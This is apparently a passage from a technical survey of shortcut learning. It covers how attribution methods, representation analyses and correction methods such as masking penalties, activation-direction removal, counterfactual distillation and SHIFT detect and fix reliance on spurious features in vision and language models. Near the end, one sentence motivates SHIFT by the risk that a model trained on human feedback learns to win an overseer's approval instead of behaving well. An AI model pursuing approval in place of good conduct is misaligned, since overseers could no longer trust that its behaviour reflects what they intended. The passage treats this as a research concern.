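| C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The attribution is the contribution at 0.5 minus the contribution at 0. Models A and B both get a score of zero, although B responds strongly to small changes in the watermark and A doesn't respond at all. Models A and C behave identically near this X-ray but get different scores.

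The main theorem says that such examples exist for any two behaviours that a user might want to tell apart, provided the models can be flexible enough, as neural networks can. Any rule that judges from the attribution alone then satisfies

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the share the rule catches among models that respond to the feature, and specificity is the share it clears among models that do not, both taken in the worst case. Tossing a coin does as well as the rule, since its sensitivity and specificity are each 0.5 and add up to 1.

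This result is weaker for detecting shortcuts than it may sound, because the theorem covers the worst case over all possible models, and training might rarely produce such cases. The theorem also concerns changes that are small compared with the distance to at least some of the comparison inputs, whereas a hospital tag is usually either present or absent. In the example, the attribution correctly gives the effect of removing the watermark altogether, which is 0 for A and B and 0.5 for C. Attribution is not guaranteed to give the correct effect when features interact, as with the horse and the car in the earlier relevance example.

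Bilodeau and colleagues also tested real networks, and SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, simpler methods such as gradients and LIME sometimes did much better, but on images every method was near chance. In the image tests, each feature was a single pixel, which they varied by up to 10% of its range. A tag or watermark covers many pixels that change together, so these tests don't directly measure how well a heatmap would expose one. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring features one at a time can fail even for very simple functions if the features are correlated, and that scoring them in groups can avoid the problem.

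Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly, by changing the feature many times and observing the output. The tester must already know which feature to change. For a watermark of ten known pixels, and a model whose output can't change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would catch over 90% of models that respond to it, with no false alarms.

### Known and unknown suspects

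When people already suspect a particular feature, explanations can help confirm that a model relies on it. Adebayo and colleagues advise using images that contain the feature and explaining the class it is supposed to predict. But a direct intervention is usually simpler and more reliable. Their spurious score, for example, only requires adding the feature to some images and counting how many answers change. It identified the models that relied on blur, which the explanations mostly could not do.

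Explanations would be most valuable when nobody suspects a particular shortcut, but that is where the evidence for them is weakest. Clustering attribution maps did lead researchers to a shortcut they hadn't suspected, the padding around the aeroplanes, though they were experts with thousands of images and plenty of time. Automatic searches for concepts also have limits. Adebayo and colleagues tried one that cuts images into segments and treats these as candidate concepts. It isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples they tested, and it did not work for stripes or blur.

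Another approach is to specify the genuine feature instead of the spurious one. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, use pictures in which people have drawn a box around the object. A vision transformer is a network that splits each picture into patches, 196 in this case, and processes them as a sequence. The method removes one patch at a time and records how far the model's confidence in the right answer falls. It then divides the largest fall outside the box by the largest fall inside. If these are 0.25 and 0.10, the ratio is 2.5, and the model relies more on some background patch than on any part of the object. Removing a patch entirely also avoids a weakness of methods such as LIME, in which the grey used to cover part of a picture may itself affect the model's output.

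On ImageNet, the method found pictures in which the most influential patches covered a watermark, without being set up to look for watermarks. Three models with the same architecture but different training also had different average ratios (0.35, 0.64 and 0.68) on pictures that all of them classified correctly. But a high ratio is only a reason to look more closely. Space bars, pucks and ping-pong balls were among the classes with the highest ratios, and these objects are tiny in many of the pictures. Some boxes were also wrong or inconsistent. The box covered a few plants in one picture of rapeseed and the whole field in another. Kang and colleagues looked through several hundred pictures to work out the causes. The method would also miss a spurious feature inside the box, and it might miss a blurred background, since removing one patch leaves the rest of the blur in place.

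For text, *UNMASK* (2026) describes a way to list possible shortcuts. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that recur but aren't logically necessary for the task. For each pattern, it also writes a short program that checks whether a text contains it. A second language model later edits texts to test these patterns. Kuhn et al. (2025), in *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers*, report that their automatic method finds shortcuts that human experts consider meaningful. These tools identify possible shortcuts that people can then test by intervention, but they can't guarantee that the list is complete.

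## Spurious features in pretrained models

A model can represent a spurious feature prominently before anyone has chosen a task for it. Developers often start from a pretrained model, which has learned from a very large collection of images, usually without labels. It turns each image into a list of numbers called a representation. To detect a disease, developers can leave the pretrained model unchanged and train a small classifier on its representations, which takes far fewer labelled images than training a whole network. But if the representation depends heavily on text in the corner of an X-ray and only slightly on the lungs, the text will be easier than the lungs for every classifier built on it to use.

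Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found problems of this kind in several widely used image models, and in programs that detect faulty products. (The journal version is *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025).)

### Explaining why two images are similar

An attribution map normally explains the score for a class, and a model trained without labels has no classes. It does have similarities. If Φ(x) is the representation of image x, a common measure of how similar the model makes two images is

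similarity = Φ(x) · Φ(x′) = Σₖ Φₖ(x) Φₖ(x′)

Kauffmann and colleagues explained this number with BiLRP, an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation. For each entry k of the representation, ordinary propagation gives the relevance rᵢₖ of every part i of the first image, and r′ⱼₖ of every part j of the second. BiLRP multiplies them and adds up the results:

contribution of the pair (i, j) = Σₖ rᵢₖ r′ⱼₖ

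For example, suppose that two X-rays each contain text and lungs, and that the representation has two entries. Text adds 3 to the first entry, and lungs add 1 to each. Both X-rays then have the representation (4, 1), and their similarity is 4 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 17. It divides up as follows:

| | Text in second X-ray | Lungs in second X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Text in first X-ray | 9 | 3 |
| Lungs in first X-ray | 3 | 2 |

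More than half of the similarity comes from the two pieces of text, and only 2 of the 17 come from comparing lungs with lungs.

The researchers applied BiLRP to PubMedCLIP, a version of the image model CLIP further trained on radiology images and their captions. They trained a linear classifier on its representations to detect COVID-19, using negative X-rays mostly from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and positive ones from an online collection. As in the earlier COVID-19 datasets, the diagnosis is confounded with the source of the X-ray, though slightly less so because the online collection also supplied some negatives.

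The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It got every NIH image right but misclassified 40% of the online collection's negatives as COVID-19 (10 of only 25 in the test set). BiLRP showed that the similarity between positive X-rays came largely from text annotations, and heatmaps showed that the classifier relied on such annotations too. It treated the annotations in the upper right corner of the NIH images as evidence against COVID-19, and the online collection's negatives lacked this evidence.

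The classifier's score can also be written as a weighted sum of similarities to the training images, which is how a fault in the similarities reaches the diagnosis:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ Φ(x) · Φ(xᵢ) + θ

Still, with data like these, a classifier could have learned a shortcut from almost any representation. The researchers also did not report editing the text out of the X-rays. Their experiments on ordinary photographs are more informative because they compare several pretrained models on the same task.

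### Logos on trucks and people holding fish

The researchers trained two linear classifiers on each of four general image models, one for 8 kinds of truck and one for 16 kinds of fish. All four models had the same basic architecture. Three of them (CLIP, SimCLR and BarlowTwins) had learned without class labels, and the fourth had learned with them.

BiLRP showed that CLIP represented two pictures of garbage trucks as similar because both had a logo in the lower left corner. SimCLR and BarlowTwins relied on the trucks themselves. In pictures of people holding fish, all three models relied on the people, and CLIP relied particularly on their faces.

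To test the first finding, the researchers pasted a similar logo into every truck picture. To test the second, they kept only the fish pictures that contained people, and reweighted them so that the presence of a person no longer favoured certain kinds of fish. The classifiers' accuracy was as follows:

| Pretrained model | Trucks | Trucks with added logo | Fish | Fish with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
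| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| BarlowTwins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

Adding the logo lowered the CLIP classifier's accuracy by 4.5 points and the other models' by less than one, so the CLIP classifier fell behind the model trained with labels. About 55% of its errors on the edited pictures were other vehicles misclassified as garbage trucks, compared with under 15% for the other models. Since only the logo changed, this is strong evidence that the logo caused these errors.

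The fish result is harder to interpret because every model also scored lower on fish pictures without people than on the full set, and only BarlowTwins lost much more with people (7.5 points) than without them (2.0). The types of error fit the explanation better. When SimCLR and BarlowTwins misclassified pictures with people, they chose one of the six kinds of fish that people most often pose with over 70% of the time, compared with 55% for the model trained with labels.

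### How the training objective produces the effect

SimCLR and BarlowTwins are trained to give similar representations to two versions of the same picture, each cropped and recoloured differently. A person in the middle of the picture appears in most crops and is enough to match them, so the model would gain little by also representing the fish. A logo near the edge often falls outside the crop, which presumably explains why these models mostly ignored it.

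CLIP learns to match pictures from the internet with the text that accompanied them. Printed words and faces often help identify the right text, so CLIP represents them strongly. Relying on them is a sound way to match pictures with captions. A printed logo becomes a spurious feature only when someone uses CLIP's representation to classify trucks.

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these shortcuts come more from the training method than from the data. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not fully isolate the method, because CLIP learned from a different set of pictures. The model trained with labels also had an advantage, because its training labels included trucks and fish. A cleaner test would train the same network on the same pictures, once with each objective.

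The researchers corrected CLIP itself by removing the few channels in an early layer that responded most strongly to text, and left the method for training the classifier unchanged. With five channels removed, accuracy on trucks with the added logo rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, and accuracy on the original pictures was 85.2%. With twenty removed, both accuracies fell to 81.2%. This correction could help every classifier later built on CLIP, though it would presumably hurt one that has to recognise shop signs.

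PubMedCLIP inherited its reliance on text from CLIP, according to *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an account from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work. The account calls widely reused models like CLIP a "single point of failure".

### An anomaly detector that missed defects in cleaner images

Factories use anomaly detectors to find faulty products. Faults are rare and varied, so these programs usually learn only from pictures of good products and flag whatever differs from them. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a simple detector called D2Neighbors on pictures of bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. Its anomaly score is approximately the squared distance to the nearest training images:

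score(x) = soft minimum over j of ‖x − uⱼ‖²

Here uⱼ is a training image, and the soft minimum gives most weight to the closest ones. To explain a score, the researchers first divided it among the training images, with most going to the closest, and then divided each image's share among the pixels in proportion to (xᵢ − uⱼᵢ)². To attribute the score to patterns of different sizes, they also rewrote each image as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, which did not change the detector's output.

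The heatmaps mostly marked the real defects, but a sizeable part of the score came from fine detail elsewhere, such as wood grain or single toothbrush bristles.

Suppose a detector scores each product by summing the squared pixel differences between its image and the nearest training image. A scratch causes a difference of 3 at one pixel, and harmless noise causes a difference of 1 at nine others. The scratched product scores 18, with 9 from the scratch and 9 from the noise. A good product with the same noise scores 9, so a threshold of 12 separates the two. If a better camera halves the noise differences, the scratched product scores only 9 + 9 × 0.25 = 11.25, and the detector misses the scratch.

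The researchers produced the same effect by changing how they shrank the pictures. The new method improved the images by smoothing away fine noise, but the share of defects that D2Neighbors missed rose from 4% to 26%. Its F1 score, which combines the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. The F1 score of PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector that uses features from a pretrained network, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. Choosing a new threshold might recover some of this loss, but a factory would first have to notice that it needed one.

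Blurring all the images, before training and in use, raised the two detectors' F1 scores on the new images to 0.93 and 0.96. This supports the explanation, since blurring removes the fine patterns described in it.

### Hospital signatures in tissue slides

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of stained tissue. Laboratories cut and stain the tissue differently and use different scanners, so digital slides carry traces of where they came from. Developers have pretrained many models on such slides, and other researchers build classifiers for particular cancers on top of these models.

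De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten pathology foundation models on 2,000 small image patches from five medical centres, covering five cancer types. A linear classifier using the representations of one model, Phikon-v2, identified the medical centre with 99.3% accuracy but the cancer type with only 83%.

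They also examined each patch's 50 nearest neighbours, the patches with the most similar representations. Their robustness index is the number of neighbours with the same cancer divided by the number from the same centre. If 30 of the 50 share the cancer and 40 share the centre, the index is 0.75, about the value for Phikon-v2. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1.

A larger comparison by Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026, covered 20 models and 34 medical centres. BIFOLD reports that the hospital could be identified from the models' representations with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the classifier had associated with healthy tissue.

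### Encoding a feature and using it

These accuracies show that the representations encode the hospital, but a classifier built on them may not use it. Suppose t is 1 for a tumour patch and −1 for a normal patch, and h is 1 for hospital A and −1 for hospital B. In the table, a linear classifier learns the smallest weights that give every tumour patch a score of 1 and every normal patch a score of −1. The last column gives the classifier's score for a tumour patch from hospital B.

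| Representation | Training data | Learned score | Tumour from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (t, 3h) | Both hospitals supply both kinds of tissue | t | 1 (right) |
| (t, 3h) | All tumours from A, all normal tissue from B | 0.1t + 0.9h | −0.8 (wrong) |
| (t, h/3) | All tumours from A, all normal tissue from B | 0.9t + 0.1h | 0.8 (right) |

The hospital can be read perfectly from the representation in all three rows, but only the second row's classifier gets the tumour wrong. The error depends on whether the hospital predicts the label in the classifier's training data and, if so, on how strongly the representation expresses the hospital compared with the disease. Similarly, in the photoacoustic study described earlier, a network trained on balanced data still encoded the device but did not noticeably use it for diagnosis.

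To separate encoding from use, researchers have to vary the hospital independently of the disease and measure the classifier's answers. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, trained linear classifiers on sets of patches in which centre and diagnosis were increasingly correlated, and measured how much performance each one lost. They compared this loss with a margin calculated from the representation alone:

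margin = (d_centre − d_disease) / (d_centre + d_disease)

Here d_disease is a patch's average distance to the nearest patches with the same diagnosis from other centres, and d_centre is its average distance to the nearest patches with a different diagnosis from the same centre. If d_disease is 0.2 and d_centre is 0.3, the margin is 0.2. A negative margin means that the centre matters more than the disease for that patch.

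On a dataset of breast cancer spread to lymph nodes, all 20 models encoded which medical centre a patch came from, with accuracies of 91% to 100%. But their median margins ranged from −0.44 to 0.20, and models with higher margins lost less performance when the centre became a shortcut. Across three datasets, the rank correlation was between 0.88 and 0.93 when the test patches came from familiar centres, and between 0.64 and 0.85 when they came from new ones.

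The difference between encoding the centre and using it was especially clear in four models that represent whole slides. The centre could be read almost perfectly from all four, but their loss of above-chance performance, summarised over all levels of correlation, ranged from 6.5% to 24.5%. Readability is still somewhat informative about risk. Among the 20 patch models, those from which a simple nearest-neighbour classifier could best identify the centre nearly always had the lowest margins.

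### The same slide on five scanners

A more direct test of an existing classifier is to scan the same slide again on another machine. The tissue and stain stay the same, so any systematic change in the classifier's predictions must come from the scanner. Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, did this with 384 breast cancer slides and five scanners. They trained classifiers on other slides, using representations from 14 pretrained models, to predict tumour grade and three markers that help doctors choose a treatment.

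The AUC was mostly similar across scanners, but it only measures how well a classifier ranks patients. The predicted probabilities often shifted between scanners. If every patient's probability fell by 10 points, the ranking would be unchanged, but a patient at 55% would drop below a 50% threshold. Agreement between the classifications from different scanners, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from about 0.4 to 0.85 depending on the model and the task. The probabilities were nearly identical for two scanners of the same make and model, which suggests that the differences were not just random variation between scans.

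The slide scanner can change a classifier's answer even when the AUC barely changes. A classifier can be sensitive to colour or sharpness without having learned that they predict the disease, so this sensitivity is not necessarily a learned shortcut. The size of the problem also varies. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology models*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, found encouraging robustness in several models, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains.

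Most of the hospital signature also seems unnecessary for diagnosis. Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, trained an adapter to remove hospital information from existing representations, and disease classification stayed as accurate or improved. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes a way to train pathology models to represent matching tissue similarly across scanners and stains. The method raised the scores of all seven models tested on a later version of the robustness index, which runs from 0 to 1. Phikon-v2 improved the most, from 0.47 to 0.84. On the same benchmark, no model's average nearest-neighbour classification accuracy changed by more than half a percentage point, but on other tests several models' probabilities became less well calibrated.

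## Whether correcting a detected shortcut restores performance

If an explanation has correctly identified a shortcut, stopping the model from using it should make the model more accurate where the spurious feature is misleading. Removing CLIP's text channels, for example, restored the accuracy it had lost because of a pasted logo. Correction therefore also tests the diagnosis, but imperfectly, because it can fail even when the diagnosis was right, and accuracy can rise for other reasons, such as extra training on more varied images.

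Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods on small image datasets with strong shortcuts. Three of the methods use explanations and two do not.

### Nine versions of five datasets

| Dataset | Task and genuine feature | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Whether a small square is dark or bright | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling | Whether a celebrity is smiling | Opacity of a watermark |
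| Blond | Whether a celebrity has blond hair | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Whether tissue contains breast cancer | Colour cast, which differs between two hospitals |
| Follicles | Whether an ovarian follicle has started to grow, judged by its layers of cells | Size of the follicle |

The researchers made two versions of each of the first four datasets, with 1,000 images per version. In the symmetric version, the spurious feature matched the label in 98% of the images in each class. This left two small groups in which the feature was misleading, each with eight training images and two validation images. In the asymmetric version, the feature was evenly split in one class and matched the label in 98% of the other, which left only one small group. They used the 1,507 follicle images unchanged, and size matched the label in about 82% of them.

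On the symmetric version of Squares, an uncorrected network got 97.5% of the validation images right, but its worst-group accuracy on a balanced test set was 1.8%. It had classified every training image correctly, including the few with a misleading background, but had apparently memorised those exceptions without learning anything general from them.

### Two methods that don't use explanations

Group-robust training (Group DRO) replaces the average error with a weighted sum over groups:

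loss = Σ w_g × (average error in group g)

The weight w_g grows when the model does badly on group g, so training concentrates on the groups where the shortcut fails. A large network can still memorise a small group, so the method also needs a strong penalty on large network weights.

Last-layer retraining (Deep Feature Reweighting) assumes that the network has already learned the genuine feature but that its final layer gives the spurious one too much weight. It retrains only the final layer, using a set with equally many images from each group. For most of the datasets here, the set had eight images from each of four groups. The network usually classified all 32 correctly before retraining, so there was almost no error left to learn from. The method's developers recommend using fresh images. Delzer and Bender reused training images to give every method the same data, which probably put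 this method at a disadvantage.

### Penalising reliance on irrelevant regions

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, corrected models by adding a penalty to the training loss. Someone first marks the parts of each image that should not matter. The mask Aₙⱼ is 1 if pixel j of image n is irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and the loss is

−Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ × ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

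Here yₙₖ is 1 if image n belongs to class k, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives that class. The first term is the ordinary prediction error. The second measures how strongly the predictions respond to small changes in irrelevant pixels xₙⱼ. The third penalizes large network weights θᵢ.

The earlier X-ray classifier gave the tag a weight of 2.94 and the opacity a weight of 1.10. If someone marks the tag as irrelevant, training will push its weight towards zero unless λ₁ is very small, leaving a classifier that relies on the opacity. This happens because, for a sick patient whose tag and opacity both point to "sick", the prediction error is only about 0.02, while the squared response to the tag is about 8. The classifier's accuracy will rise from 10% to 75% at the hospital with misleading tags, but fall from 95% to 75% at the original hospital. A correction can therefore work as intended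 and still reduce accuracy on ordinary data.

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. The shade of the patch depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training but only 55% on the test, while the same kind of network scored 96% on digits without patches. Penalising reliance on the patches restored the test score to about 96%, which is close to ideal confirmation that the patches had caused the loss of accuracy.

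The method worked best when the prediction error and the penalty were of similar size, and a much stronger penalty reduced the network to guessing. Developers can't rely on validation scores to choose the penalty's strength, because the validation images usually contain the same shortcut.

The researchers also tried a version for cases where nobody knows which regions to mark. They trained a model, marked as irrelevant whatever it relied on most, trained another model, and repeated this so that an expert could choose among the results. On the digits, the second model already recovered the lost accuracy. But by the last round, some models had gone back to using the patches, so preventing a model from using one feature does not guarantee that it will use a better one.

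### Removing a direction from the activations

A mask is of little use against a feature that covers the whole image, such as a colour cast. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* describes a correction that works on the network's internal activations. Researchers collect images of one class with and without the spurious feature, then find a direction v in one layer that separates them, much as TCAV does for a concept. They then insert an extra step after that layer, which changes the activations a to

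a′ = a − (v · a)v + (v · z)v

where v has length 1 and z is the average activation of images without the feature. Every image now has the same value along v, so the later layers can't use that direction to tell images apart. The method doesn't require retraining, although Delzer and Bender did retrain the later layers briefly.

Suppose the layer has two units, v is (0.6, 0.8), and images without a tag have an average value of 1 along v. A tagged image with activations (5, 5) has a value of 7 along v. The extra step subtracts 6 times v, which gives activations of (1.4, 0.2) and a value of 1 along v.

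This assumes that the directions for all genuine features are at right angles to v. If opacity raises the first unit, its direction overlaps with v. The correction then reduces an increase of 1 in that unit to 0.64, so the network loses part of the genuine signal along with the tag.

*From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2024) reported some severe failures of this method. On one network for skin lesions, removing the direction lowered accuracy from 84.2% to 19.7% on clean images and from 62.9% to 29.6% on images with the spurious feature. Because the correction applies to every class, it can also harm other classes. Removing the direction for a timestamp that networks associated with tench, a kind of fish, made the networks worse at recognising things like digital clocks and scoreboards, for which digits are a genuine feature.

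Their alternative keeps the direction but penalises the network for responding to it:

penalty = (∇f · v)²

where ∇f · v is the network's sensitivity to the feature, calculated as in TCAV. This requires retraining the later layers, but the penalty can apply to a single class, so a network can ignore timestamps when identifying tench and still use digits to recognise clocks.

They also changed how they find v. A classifier that separates two groups of images may use noise in the activations, so its direction may not point from one group to the other. They instead based the direction on the correlation between each activation and the presence of the feature. Its alignment with the true change in activations averaged over 90%, compared with under 60% for the classifier's direction.

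The table gives the accuracy of one type of network, VGG-16, on images that contained the spurious feature:

| Correction | Bone age, brighter images | Skin lesions, near-invisible message in the pixels | ImageNet, timestamp | Hair colour, collar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 34.9% | 43.5% | 82.8% |
| Irrelevant regions penalised | 49.8% | 42.8% | 49.6% | 91.2% |
| Direction removed | 77.4% | 49.0% | 62.6% | 60.8% |
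| Direction penalised | 77.7% | 57.0% | 62.6% | 92.6% |

Penalising regions had no effect on the reliance on brightness. The mask had to cover the whole image, including the bones, and heatmaps showed the corrected network relying on arbitrary features. Penalising the direction did at least as well as the other methods in every column, and lowered this network's accuracy on clean images by at most two points. (The next section describes a related correction that ablates SAE features.)

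### Retraining on counterfactuals

Counterfactual knowledge distillation adds the kinds of image that the training data lack. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe these steps:

1. An image generator changes each training image slightly, until the classifier switches its answer.
2. A teacher, which can be a person or another model, compares the two images and judges whether the genuine feature has changed.
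3. If it has not, the altered image joins the training data with its original label.
4. The classifier trains on the enlarged dataset, and the process can then repeat.

For example, suppose a network labels a face "smiling" whenever the watermark is bold. The generator may change the network's output from "not smiling" to "smiling" by darkening the watermark and leaving the mouth alone. The teacher labels the new image "not smiling", which gives an example of an unsmiling face with a bold watermark, a combination the original data hardly contained. The method can therefore work even when the spurious feature matches the label in every training image. The teacher needs to recognise a smile but doesn't need to know about the shortcut in advance.

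Developers can also choose between models by the share of counterfactuals in which the genuine feature changed, without relying on validation accuracy.

On Squares, a human teacher and two kinds of automatic teacher all improved the network, while a control teacher that accepted or rejected the altered images at random reduced its accuracy to chance. The improvement therefore came from the teachers' judgements and not just from having more images.

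The method's success also depends on the generator. On the symmetric version of Squares, the method raised the network's accuracy, averaged over the four groups, from 51.1% to 94.5% with the researchers' own generator but left it at 51.1% with two others. The gains were also smaller for classifiers built on a pretrained model. On Camelyon17, the method raised the score from 55.3% to 78.7% for a network trained from scratch, but only from 70.6% to 75.2% for a linear classifier on a pathology foundation model.

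### What the comparison found

Delzer and Bender did not test the penalty on irrelevant regions. These are the worst-group accuracies of the other methods, in per cent. All of these methods had the true group labels except counterfactual distillation, which doesn't use group labels.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Counterfactual distillation | Direction penalised | Group-robust training | Direction removed | Last-layer retraining |
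|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 88.3 | 53.6 | 50.3 | 37.3 | 4.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 58.8 | 63.0 | 50.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 4.8 | 27.6 | 34.1 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 84.4 | 65.4 | 42.7 | 14.3 | 1.5 |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 43.0 | 55.8 | 41.8 |
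| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 45.9 | 68.7 | 53.9 | 62.6 | 23.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 36.2 | 54.9 | 75.6 | 65.3 | 60.5 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 70.8 |
| Average | 22.3 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 48.4 | 47.9 | 35.8 |

Most corrections helped, which supports the diagnoses, but few came close to removing the problem. Many of the corrected networks still scored lower in their worst group than guessing would, which is about 50% with two classes.

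The paper concludes that explanation-based methods generally did better, which is true of two of the three. The third, removing the direction, did no better than group-robust training on worst-group accuracy, although its average accuracy was about four points higher when the four groups were weighted equally.

Counterfactual distillation had the highest average, but there are reasons to be careful about its lead. Both researchers had helped to develop it. Its teacher in these tests was a network trained on balanced data, which gave it information the other methods lacked, although those methods had the true group labels. Results for the other methods can also vary a lot. For last-layer retraining on Follicles, Bender and colleagues reported an average accuracy across groups of 73.3%, while the later comparison reported 82.7%.

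The method also failed on the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, where worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The altered tissue images looked plausible to the researchers, who couldn't work out what had gone wrong, though a pathologist might have. This is a serious limitation for a method whose main advantage is that people can judge its images.

### Corrections without known group labels

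Four of the five methods need group labels for at least some images, and developers seldom have these labels. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the tests with labels from SpRAy's heatmap clusters. They obtained usable labels for only five of the nine datasets, and they usually had to draw the clusters by hand, knowing what they were looking for.

The errors were most common in the small groups, where each image matters most. In the symmetric version of Smiling, only about 6 of the 30 images that SpRAy put into one small group belonged there. On one version of Camelyon17, it picked out a black bar that covered part of some images and missed the difference in colour.

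Poor labels could cause a correction to lower accuracy. On the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, group-robust training raised worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 75.6% with the true labels, but lowered it to 38.6% with SpRAy's labels. A developer who saw only the second result might wrongly conclude that colour was not the problem.

Validation scores could be a poor guide for choosing a corrected model, even on Follicles, whose small groups were larger than those in the other datasets. The version of direction removal that did best in validation averaged 76.6% across the test groups. Another version, which differed only in how it calculated the direction, would have averaged 81.1%.

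### When the explanation changes but the behaviour doesn't

A correction can make an explanation look better without fixing the model. Dreyer and colleagues measured how often a small step along the timestamp's direction would raise a network's score for the class. For a network that ignores timestamps, this should happen about half the time. In one network, it happened for 99% of images with a timestamp before correction and 21% after the direction was removed, but accuracy on those images rose only from 53.2% to 54.6%. Penalising the direction raised accuracy to 70.8%, so the network was capable of much better answers.

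The measure counts only whether the response is positive or negative, not how large it is, which makes it easy to misread. A more general problem is that people can alter networks to produce almost any attribution map they want without changing the predictions, as research cited in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* shows. A penalty on explanations might therefore teach a network to produce better maps while still using the shortcut. To check whether it still does, researchers need to add the spurious feature to new images and look at the network's answers, as Dreyer and colleagues did for three of their four datasets.

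### A vision-language model as the judge

Marking irrelevant regions in thousands of images takes a lot of expert time. *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a vision-language model, which processes both images and text. An expert writes a short description of each class, such as what an arthritic knee looks like. The method then selects the training images on which the classifier is most confident, since these are more likely to contain a shortcut, and divides each attribution map into a few regions. The vision-language model compares the regions with the description and generates an explanation of which ones are irrelevant. A second step converts this explanation into a yes or no for each region, and these labels form the mask in Ross and colleagues' loss.

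One test used 1,000 knee X-rays, with a letter marking the left or right knee on half of the healthy knees but only 2.5% of the arthritic ones. The researchers tried three models as the judge. The table shows how often a region that the judge rejected really contained part of the letter, and how much the correction raised worst-group accuracy:

| Judge | Correct rejections | Gain in worst-group accuracy |
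|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 9 points |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 16 points |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 20 points |

With GPT-4o as the judge, overall accuracy did not fall. Training on equal numbers of images from each group raised worst-group accuracy even more, but lowered overall accuracy considerably. In a user study, 18 people with a background in data science and some familiarity with medical imaging agreed with the judge's choice of irrelevant regions 88% of the time.

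The judge only had to notice that a letter was not part of the knee, without deciding which parts of the knee were medically relevant. In pictures of skin lesions, it rejected almost everything outside the lesion, including regions without the coloured bandages, the known spurious feature. This can remove shortcuts that nobody has noticed, but it would not help with a spurious feature that overlaps the lesion. Some experts may also struggle to put into words what they look for.

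More than half of the regions that GPT-4o-mini rejected did not contain the letter, but the correction still raised worst-group accuracy by 9 points. Better performance after a correction can therefore show that the model now relies less on a shortcut, but it does not confirm the diagnosis, because many of the explanations behind the correction may be wrong.

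## A profession classifier that used gender

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) describe a way to correct shortcuts in language models without training examples in which the spurious feature is misleading. Most other methods need such examples or have to create them. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, and it learned to rely heavily on gender. They used sparse autoencoders to split the language model's activations into SAE features, judged which of the most influential features were unrelated to profession, and ablated those.

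The researchers call this method SHIFT, short for Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming. Their wider motive concerns AI systems trained on human feedback, where good behaviour may coincide with an overseer's approval throughout training. The training data then can't determine which of the two a model learns.

### Data in which gender and profession always agree

The biographies came from Bias in Bios, a dataset labeled by profession and gender. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses. The test set contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

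Reweighting can't separate the two signals in such training data. Suppose that example i has weight wᵢ, and that training minimises

Σᵢ wᵢ × errorᵢ

A rule that classifies every woman as a nurse and every man as a professor makes no errors on the training set, so this sum is zero whatever the weights are. Group-robust training also fails because, as with the COVID-19 X-rays, the groups that would expose the rule are empty. Here, those groups are male nurses and female professors. Relabelling doesn't help either, because every label is already correct, and replacing the profession labels with gender labels would leave the same biographies in each class. The information needed to separate gender from profession has to come from outside the training set, and in SHIFT it comes from a person who knows that pronouns are irrelevant to the task.

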